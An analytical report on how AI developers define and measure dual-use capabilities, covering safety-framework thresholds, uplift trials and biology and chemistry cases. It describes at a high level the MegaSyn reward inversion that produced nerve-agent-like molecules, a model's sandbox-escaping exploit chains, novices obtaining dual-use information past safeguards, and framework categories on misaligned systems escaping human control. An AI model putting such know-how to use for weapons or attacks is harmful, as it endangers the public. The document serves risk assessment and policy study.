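OpenAI has the most explicit selection rules. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
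- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it from following.

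Three areas are currently on OpenAI's tracked list, and the company describes each by its benefits as well as its dangers. Biological and chemical skill, for instance, can lead to "discoveries and cures" but also make weapons easier to create. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, although few things are more dangerous, because OpenAI says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. They are in a lower tier of "research categories", for which the company is still working out the threats and the tests. The tracked list therefore contains risks that OpenAI thinks it can measure and manage in this way, and does not rank risks by how dangerous they are.

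Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no comparable set of criteria. It focuses on the catastrophic risks that the company considers most important, such as existential threats, and commits the company to explaining in periodic risk reports how it chooses which threats to assess.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. The framework defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm through one of those paths. Since April, it has also included "tracked capability levels" for some lesser but still significant harms.

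The companies build similar products, but their lists differ a good deal.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Critical level, and a lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
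| Hacking | Tracked | No threshold | Critical level |
| Manipulation | Outside the Preparedness Framework | No threshold | Critical level, marked as exploratory |
| Automating AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| Escaping human control | Research categories | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

Surprisingly, this policy sets no level of hacking ability at which Anthropic must impose restrictions, even though the company rates Mythos 5 highly at hacking. Anthropic restricts that ability anyway, as the dispute over export licences showed, so the absence of a threshold is poor evidence that an ability is harmless.

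Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is also unusual because it depends partly on how a model is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model could therefore cross the threshold without gaining new capabilities if a company gave it more access.

### What evidence would meet a threshold

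OpenAI defines two capability levels in each area it tracks. A "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For hacking, a model reaches the Critical level if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

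GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

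Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that started when the browser opened a web page, escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" critical systems. The expert tests covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI presumably reasoned that a model that can break these could break others too. That inference is sensible, and the framework lets the company use its judgement on all the evidence, but someone less cautious could have concluded from the same results that the threshold was not met.

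The two levels have had critics since OpenAI adopted them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another blog post, calls the High level for hacking vague and the Critical level extremely high, though the Critical level proved reachable less than seventeen months after OpenAI published it. The post also objects that the High level requires a model to automate attacks, when a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before that. This seems the most serious complaint, because a skilled intruder who works ten times faster with a model's help is dangerous even if he has to guide every step.

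Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because the company no longer considered it adequate for the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds.

In Anthropic's policy, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to make such weapons. The policy gives the example of a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, that would ordinarily have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model meets the threshold if it lets the team manage without that specialist, from designing the agent to releasing it.

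Nobody can check this directly without making a weapon. Evidence would have to come from safer substitutes, such as tests of whether recent PhDs using the model can solve difficult but harmless design problems as well as specialists do. Anthropic doesn't commit to any particular test. It says AI is developing too fast to specify the deciding evaluations in advance, so it relies on detailed arguments about risk instead. This avoids the common problem of models outgrowing fixed tests, but it also means that an outsider can't say beforehand what result would oblige the company to admit that a model had crossed the threshold.

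A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for hacking if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The baseline for that uplift is a world without generative AI. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see whether a model is getting close, and tries to give the model suitable tools and computing time. A high score would be part of the evidence, but estimating expected harm would also require estimates of how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how well the victims could defend themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

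Under this wording, whether a model meets the threshold depends on outside circumstances as well as on the model's capabilities. If software makers fixed most of the flaws that such models can find, an equally capable model released a few years later might not meet the threshold. OpenAI's wording depends less on circumstances because it describes what the model can do to well-defended systems, although what counts as well defended will also change.

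### Whether the term excludes anything

A common objection is that the label "dual-use" is empty because any general ability can be used for harm as well as good. Kaffee and colleagues cite a 2011 paper that called machine learning "in most cases a general purpose or dual use technology", with countless applications. Even arithmetic and reading are useful to bomb-makers, and a term that covers them doesn't help a developer decide what to test or restrict.

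Under a narrower definition, a capability is dual-use only if the possible harm is severe, somebody can describe the path from the capability to that harm, and the model contributes something that people could not easily get without it. Being of some use to a wrongdoer isn't enough. OpenAI uses much the same criteria, requiring that a risk be plausible, severe and net new. This definition is only convincing if it separates real capabilities in a sensible way.

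Writing fluent prose should fail the test for a dual-use capability, and it mostly does. A blackmailer can use a well-written letter, but so can anyone else, and literate people could write threatening letters before language models existed. Good prose might make a weapons manual easier to read, but the manual is dangerous because of the technical knowledge in it.

Severity is harder to judge. A model can write a million scam letters in different languages, and small thefts can add up to an enormous sum. OpenAI's fifth criterion would probably exclude this harm, because the losses build up gradually and banks and police have time to respond. Someone who counted the accumulated losses could reasonably consider it severe. Even then, it would depend at least as much on stolen address lists and payment channels as on the writing. Changing people's beliefs through long, personal conversations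 is a different ability and needs its own assessment.

Finding unknown software flaws meets the definition if the model is good enough at it. An intruder who breaks into a hospital or power company could do severe harm, and finding an unknown flaw is a direct step towards breaking in. Astra also contributes substantially, because it can find such flaws and build working attacks without a person guiding each step, which otherwise takes scarce experts. The capability has a clear legitimate use too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, notes that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also enable attackers.

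The level of skill also matters. A model that notices a careless line in a student's homework is finding a flaw, but that level of skill poses no threat to a power company. The dual-use label should therefore apply to an ability only above a certain level, which is why companies need thresholds as well as lists of areas.

**Planning virology experiments** is the difficult case. The potential harm is severe, because a virus can spread far beyond where it is released, but how closely the skill is tied to that harm depends on the experiment. Much of the skill is choosing controls, working out quantities and deciding what to do when cells die unexpectedly, all of which a student needs to test a drug against the common cold. A plan for growing and preparing a dangerous virus is much closer to the harm. OpenAI's tests cover the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to its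 release, and also include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

The model's contribution is the hardest part to judge. An experienced virologist may learn little from a plan for growing a known virus, while a beginner may learn a lot but still fail for lack of laboratory skill or equipment. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with only basic technical training, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. This is the right kind of test, but reading the plan alone isn't enough to apply it. Virology planning is therefore dual-use in some models and not in others, and finding out which requires experiments with people.

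One way to keep the term "dual-use" from covering every ability is to consider how good the model is and what its users could have done without it. People then can't tell whether an ability is dual-use from its name alone.

A definition that takes this into account treats dual use as a property of the ability. A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do, when people prompt, equip and test it well, that serves legitimate work and could also contribute materially to severe harm. OpenAI's figures show roughly what "severe" means, though a lower threshold would also be defensible. A contribution is material if it makes the harm substantially more likely or more serious than under a stated baseline, such as the tools available before generative AI. A capability is dual-use even if safeguards keep the public from reaching it and nobody has misused it yet. The harm could come from a malicious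 user or from the model's own unintended behaviour. Kaffee and colleagues use "dual use" to mean the malicious reuse of well-meant work, which is a form of misuse.

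## How much a model must add before an ability counts

Deciding whether a model's contribution to harm is material requires estimating how much the model adds. The usual measure is uplift, which is a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model minus their chance without it. "Without it" can mean several things.

Suppose that 200 people attempt some harmful task. With internet search, 0.5% of them would succeed, so one success is the expected number. With a new model the chance is 1.5%, which makes three. Against other baselines the same model looks quite different (all the figures are invented):

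| Compared with | Chance without the new model | Uplift | Extra successes among 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.1% | 1.4 points | 2.8 |
| Internet search | 0.5% | 1 point | 2 |
| A model already released | 1.3% | 0.2 points | 0.4 |

The last row matters most for deciding whether to release the new model, provided that the 200 people can get the older model's help. If the older model's developer keeps it behind strict filters, most of them are still at 0.5%.

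If the baseline moves with every release, five models in a row could each add 0.2 points without anyone objecting, although together they would add a full point. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with people who run uplift trials, quotes a researcher who calls this a "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid it by comparing their models with a fixed baseline, the world before generative AI. But against a fixed baseline, a new model will eventually appear to add help that anyone can already get, so it makes sense to report both comparisons.

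A ratio also means little without the starting chance. In the example, the model triples the chance of success, which sounds more alarming than a rise of one percentage point, though both descriptions are correct. Multiplying someone's odds by five raises a 0.5% chance to about 2.5%, and a 50% chance to 83%.

### Where the model helps

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guideline in its second public draft, covers only the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces, which it calls marginal risk. Before training a model, developers who follow it describe who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. They then estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, given the tools such people already have, including other AI models.

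A model may help with only some of the steps in a task. Suppose a task has three steps, and a person with internet search has a 10%, 25% and 20% chance of completing them. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.5%. A model that triples the first figure raises the total to 1.5%, even if it doesn't help with the other two steps. But if the last step needs a material that none of the people attempting the task can obtain, the chance is zero with or without the model.

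CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, uses ladders and gates to describe how much a model adds. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The rungs of the ladder are the things that help the actor reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment and access. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add others. A model that explains a difficult laboratory technique might therefore enable a trained team that lacks only that technique to reach the gate, while a beginner with no laboratory would remain far below it.

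The picture makes success look all-or-nothing, while the uplift formula uses the chance of success. But that chance alone can miss changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment, which CSIS also counts. If the task is defined as "break into a hospital", the formula gives no uplift for an intruder who would certainly have broken into one hospital without a model but breaks into twenty with it. The definition of the task therefore has to include its scale and a deadline.

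### Capability and risk need separate figures

Suppose the developer adds safeguards that deny the model's help to 90% of the 200 people. The 180 who get no help still have a 0.5% chance each, which gives 0.9 expected successes. The other 20 have a 1.5% chance each, which gives 0.3. The expected total falls from 3 to 1.2.

The model's abilities have not changed, but the risk has fallen by more than half. NIST calls the risk that remains after safeguards "residual risk". If a developer published only the 1.2, readers would not know how much the risk could rise if someone stole the model or got round its filters. Publishing only the 3 would exaggerate the danger of the product people can use.

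Even the 1.2 may be too low, because the 20 people who get past the safeguards are probably more persistent than the rest and perhaps more skilled. More people might also try, since a model's help can, as NIST points out, make a daunting process seem manageable. If 300 people attempted the task with an unrestricted model, the expected number of successes would be 4.5, even though uplift per person would be the same as before.

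### Four kinds of evidence

In real cases, nobody knows figures like the 0.5% and the 1.5%. Evaluators have to estimate them from tests that vary widely in cost and in how closely they resemble the harmful task.

**Knowledge tests** require the fewest resources. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). These tests are most useful when a model does badly. A model that fails questions much easier than the harmful task probably can't help much with that task, and NIST recommends using tests that require few resources to rule out danger in this way. If the result is inconclusive or worrying, developers should move on to more precise tests. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can answer every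 question correctly even if its user has no idea what to ask. NIST warns that early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

**Task benchmarks** have the model do something, such as break into a practice computer. In computer security, these tasks can closely resemble real attacks. NIST says that finding and exploiting flaws in real software may be direct evidence of a model's usefulness for attacks. Average scores can mislead, though, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that the upper limit of what a model can do matters more at the frontier. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five independent attempts and about 87% in a hundred. Zhang asks which number of attempts better reflects an attacker's time and money. Many companies describe attackers too vaguely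 to answer this.

In **expert red-teaming**, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on surprising answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. This makes the method good for discovering problems but poor for measuring uplift, because it usually has no comparison group and the result depends heavily on which experts take part and how long they have. A virologist who gets a useful answer may have already known how to ask for it and how to spot its mistakes.

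Randomised trials measure uplift most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their performance. NIST considers such trials generally more reliable than expert assessment as evidence of what people can accomplish. They are slow and expensive, so NIST offers a shortcut for developers with less money. If a trial has already measured the uplift from one model, and a new model does clearly worse on related questions, its developer can argue that the new model provides less uplift. The shortcut doesn't cover the most important case, a model that does better than its predecessors.

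### Why small trials settle little

In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 50 people succeed without the model (10%) and 9 of 50 succeed with it (18%), so the measured uplift is 8 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is the square root of (0.10 × 0.90 / 50 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 50), or about 6.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about -6 to +22 points. The result is compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that triples their success rate. A press release announcing "no significant uplift" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was harmless.

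The researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. For the earlier example, where the chance rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, they would need more than 1,500 in each. Actual trials are usually much smaller. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, the median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

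*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a small pilot and concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how a model changes the way people work. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Such descriptions can show which step a model makes easier. But companies now tie safeguards and releases to capability thresholds, so someone has to decide whether a model has crossed one.

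Evaluators more commonly respond by measuring something that happens more often than success, such as producing a good written plan. This makes differences easier to detect, but evaluators must then also infer that a good plan would lead to a completed act.

### A large trial with its thresholds set in advance

Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights used that approach on an unusually large scale to test a frontier model before its release. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, and the nuclear exercise required no training.

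Some participants planned with internet search only, and others had the model from the start. A crossover group planned with search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans written from scratch with the model and plans written with search. "Revisionist uplift" is the difference between the crossover group's revised plans and their originals.

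At least two technical experts and two experts in attackers' operations graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. Facilitators even removed giveaway phrases that mentioned the model. A difference counted as material only if it passed two tests on some measure of quality or likely success:

- It was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
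- It amounted to at least 10% of the measure's full range.

Both the generative and the revisionist comparison had to pass.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The chemical plans improved operationally when people revised them, but not scientifically. Yet in every field, the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in some cases, ranging from 19% to 69%. Good instruction therefore does not always produce uplift. The participants may have found much of the same information by searching, or failed to turn the instruction into a better plan.

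Nobody in the revisionist comparison revised a plan with search alone, so an improvement on the second day could come from the model, from four more hours of work, or from both. Requiring both comparisons to pass makes this flaw less serious, because the generative comparison doesn't have it.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether experts thought the assisted plans were likely enough to work, using the success rates of known past plots as the threshold. For radiological plans, the experts' average estimate of the chance of successful delivery was 23%, above the threshold of 7% (3 of 42 plots). For chemical plans, it was 11%, below the threshold of 55%. The radiological plans passed partly because so few earlier plots had achieved successful delivery. This check doesn't measure uplift because it didn't compare the assisted plans with unassisted ones.

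The 10% rule is also debatable. It requires a rise of 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%, so the hypothetical model that tripled the number of successes would fall far short. Ten points may be a sensible minimum for a noisy expert rating, but it would be a bad general definition of "material", because a one-point rise in the chance of mass casualties could matter more than a ten-point rise in the chance of a small fraud.

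The trial also excluded skilled people, partly out of concern that their existing ability would inflate the measured effect. That reasoning is weak, since a comparison with equally skilled people who lack the model would account for that ability. The results therefore apply to near-beginners and don't show how much the model would help a professional, although CSIS expects AI in biology to matter most to people who already have laboratories and training.

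After the trial, the developers trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses they had found and updated the system that screens its content. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Users could evidently get less help from it, though it may have kept the underlying ability.

### What goes wrong in uplift trials

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, in fields from biosecurity to education, and sorted their difficulties into nine groups. Some of these difficulties would make a model look less helpful than it is. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which is far easier to get than an experimental drug. People who have never used AI may get little out of it at first, but might do much better after six months' practice.

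Other problems could raise the figure or make it unclear what the trial measured. Participants know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how they work. The model can change during a long trial, and one researcher noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. Students or professionals have to stand in for criminals, whose motives and constraints differ.

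A trial also has to restrict people to a few ways of doing the harmful task, so a model that gives no uplift in the trial may still give uplift with a method that nobody tested. Trials show how well people use a model today, but officials often want to know how well people will use it in a few years.

Developers can partly address these problems by keeping one version of a model available for the length of a trial, and researchers can help by handing out laptops that block other AI tools or offering an amnesty to participants who admit to cheating. But a remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, paying participants for success makes them more like determined attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

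Sixteen interviews can't establish how large any of these errors usually is, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. But an expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) made a similar complaint, calling existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should be based on several studies with different designs, because weak studies may produce false confidence or lead governments to impose needless burdens.

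### Acting before uplift is proved

Running several studies takes time, and a developer may have a model ready before they are finished. One reason to restrict the model early is that, as Zhang points out, a company can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. Waiting for proof also favours release by default, since small trials will usually miss a moderate effect. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but not to be safe. NIST addresses this uncertainty with a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk that a developer estimates before release and the risk that the model may pose in use. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

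The case against is that restrictions do harm that an uplift figure doesn't measure. In the invented example, safeguards prevented 1.8 expected successes. If they also turned away 2% of 200,000 honest users, 4,000 people would lose the model's help. That loss would be small compared with mass casualties but large compared with two petty thefts. In computer security, the people turned away may be defenders, and CSIS warns against overly restricting models that defenders need to deploy before attackers do.

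Restrictions also achieve less when people can get similar help elsewhere. If the 180 people whom the safeguards turn away can all use an older, unrestricted model that gives them a 1.3% chance, the expected number of successes is 2.64, only slightly below the original 3. Honest users would face the same inconvenience for a fifth of the benefit.

Early restriction therefore makes the most sense when the possible harm is severe, no available model already gives similar help, and the release could not be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can start with a small group of users and admit more as evidence comes in, which a company that publishes the weights cannot do.

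## Biology and chemistry: designing medicines and designing agents of harm

A chemist developing a drug has to know which molecules would poison the patient. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, built MegaSyn, AI software that proposes new molecules and scores each one. A molecule gains points if the software predicts that it will act on the target of a disease and loses points if it is predicted to be toxic, so the highest scorers should be both active and safe.

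A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how people could misuse such software. To prepare, the researchers turned the penalty for toxicity into a reward and steered the program towards molecules resembling nerve agents. In less than six hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in a short paper in 2022. Ekins later presented that paper with his own reflections in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

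The team already had nearly everything it needed. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* mentions a 2015 Mac, open data and a bit of programming, and quotes Urbina as saying that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team had changed only the goal. A program can't avoid poisons unless it can predict which molecules are poisonous, so removing that ability would also make the search for medicines more dangerous.

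Nobody made any of the molecules on the list, and all the toxicity figures were predictions. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) quotes the team's description of the molecules as "virtual potential toxic molecules". He calls AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

That is a good argument about amateurs. Someone who can't make a nerve agent that chemists have known for decades gains nothing from 40,000 more names, because the hard part is getting the ingredients and equipment and surviving the work. A government with its own weapons chemists might get more from the list, but its chemists would still have to find out which predictions were right. The experiment is therefore excellent evidence that one skill serves both ends, but weak evidence that the skill contributes materially to severe harm,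 which a dual-use capability must also do.

Ekins has since asked whether the team should have done the work at all. The Swiss laboratory reviewed the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut details the team had left in.

### Who can try, and what experts can achieve

MegaSyn is a specialised design tool, a type of model that produces molecules or genetic sequences. General language models mostly give advice. They can explain a method, find relevant papers or suggest why an experiment failed, so they may increase the number of people who can attempt such work. A design tool's output would be of little use to a beginner, but it might let an expert do something they couldn't do before.

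This division is only approximate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. State programmes may improve less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter when they have the staff and laboratories to exploit it.

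The two kinds of system also need different safeguards. Developers can train a language model to decline harmful requests, because users describe what they want in words. A protein-design tool receives a shape or a sequence, which reveals nothing about the user's intentions, so it has no request to refuse. Developers can restrict access to these tools, but many publish them in full. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological tools that found 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

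Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps only partly. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA sequence model, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained the model further on such viruses and recovered some of the missing ability, though the result was modest.

### A general model that designs proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Until recently, this was work for software trained specifically on proteins, so the finding blurs the distinction between AI advisers and design tools.

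In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, had reported 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't give an exact ranking, but the general model's success rate was in the same range as the specialised tool's.

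GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The success rate varied a good deal by target, with 18 of OpenAI's 35 successes on one target and a single success on another.

In the second experiment, the models redesigned the loops that existing antibody fragments use to bind their target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound it. The rate was much higher than in the first experiment, presumably because the models were altering fragments that already worked. In a purely computational test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of cases, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

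A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. OpenAI acknowledges that specificity, stability, biological activity and safety all need later tests. A binding protein is just as far from being a harmful protein, and none of the results measure how much the model helps users cause harm. The results matter for dual use because a user can now describe a design problem in ordinary language to the same model that explains the laboratory work.

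OpenAI is also connecting language models to existing specialised tools. GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research, can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. A model that can operate specialised software could give some of an expert's abilities to people who couldn't run that software themselves. Such a model can also refuse requests, which the tools can't, but this only restrains people who use the tools through the model.

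### Better than the experts on paper

Language models now answer difficult practical questions about viruses better than virologists do. The main test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, many of them about why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed it, left out overtly hazardous material but chose methods with dual-use potential. A model has to pick every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works and even good scores look low.

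On a virology test, virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% on average, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% in June. The model also beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

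With a score of 54%, the model still got nearly half of the questions wrong. A beginner may spend a week acting on a bad answer that an experienced virologist may notice.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs) help novices with biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). They gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of difficult tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

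The comparison with experts probably overstates how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The study was also fairly small, with 10 people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming ones. But the uplift from AI compared with the internet is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities, and practice might raise their scores further. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

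### Two trials in real laboratories

Uplift is much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a small pilot by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a gene into bacteria to make them produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

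If AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot was more informative about how advice fails. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version in the final study was more accurate, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

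*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked separately on tasks that stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

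Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift, meaning the difference in success rates, is slightly negative, but too few people succeeded for this figure to mean much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because the tasks were harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

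The partial results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group reached the stage. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a planned one. The interval is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a fourfold gain like the one in the computer study unlikely for these models and these users.

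### Why good answers don't finish the experiment

Hands-on skill is part of the explanation. Students can read in a textbook that a culture must be kept free of contamination, but they learn how to hold the bottle and what healthy cells look like largely by watching someone else. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Beginners also struggle to ask for the right thing and to recognise a wrong answer. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Many also didn't use the models fully. For example, 40% never uploaded a picture, although an expert would want to see a photograph of failing cells. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

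Mistakes at the bench also take longer to discover and correct than a wrong answer on a written test, which only loses a mark. A student may not notice a mistake until days later, when the cells have died and the work has to start again. Real wrongdoers would also face difficulties that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

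These barriers may not last. The trial ended in August 2025, and the models its participants used are now well out of date. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate the importance of hands-on knowledge and that current models can guide people accurately through demanding virus work. They also describe laboratory robots that take over some of the handling. In one experiment, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble pieces of DNA correctly, and another AI system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Such robots would not supply the materials or correct a bad plan, but they make manual skill less of an obstacle for anyone with access to them.

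### Which abilities could lead to large-scale harm

Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that news reports tend to group together as "AI designs new life". The table lists them in the review's order, with examples from the review and from OpenAI's protein experiments.

| Ability | What AI has achieved |
|---|---|
| Predicting a structure or function | AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence |
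| Improving an existing sequence | Researchers used AI to make a flu-virus protein more stable |
| Designing a working protein | 35 of 322 proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound their targets |
| Generating a gene, or a group of genes that work together | Bacterial genes from Evo, an earlier DNA model, worked in experiments |
| Producing a sequence as long as a genome | Evo 2 can do this, but its output lacks some features of natural genomes |
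| Constructing a viable organism | AI-designed genomes yielded 16 viable viruses that infect bacteria |
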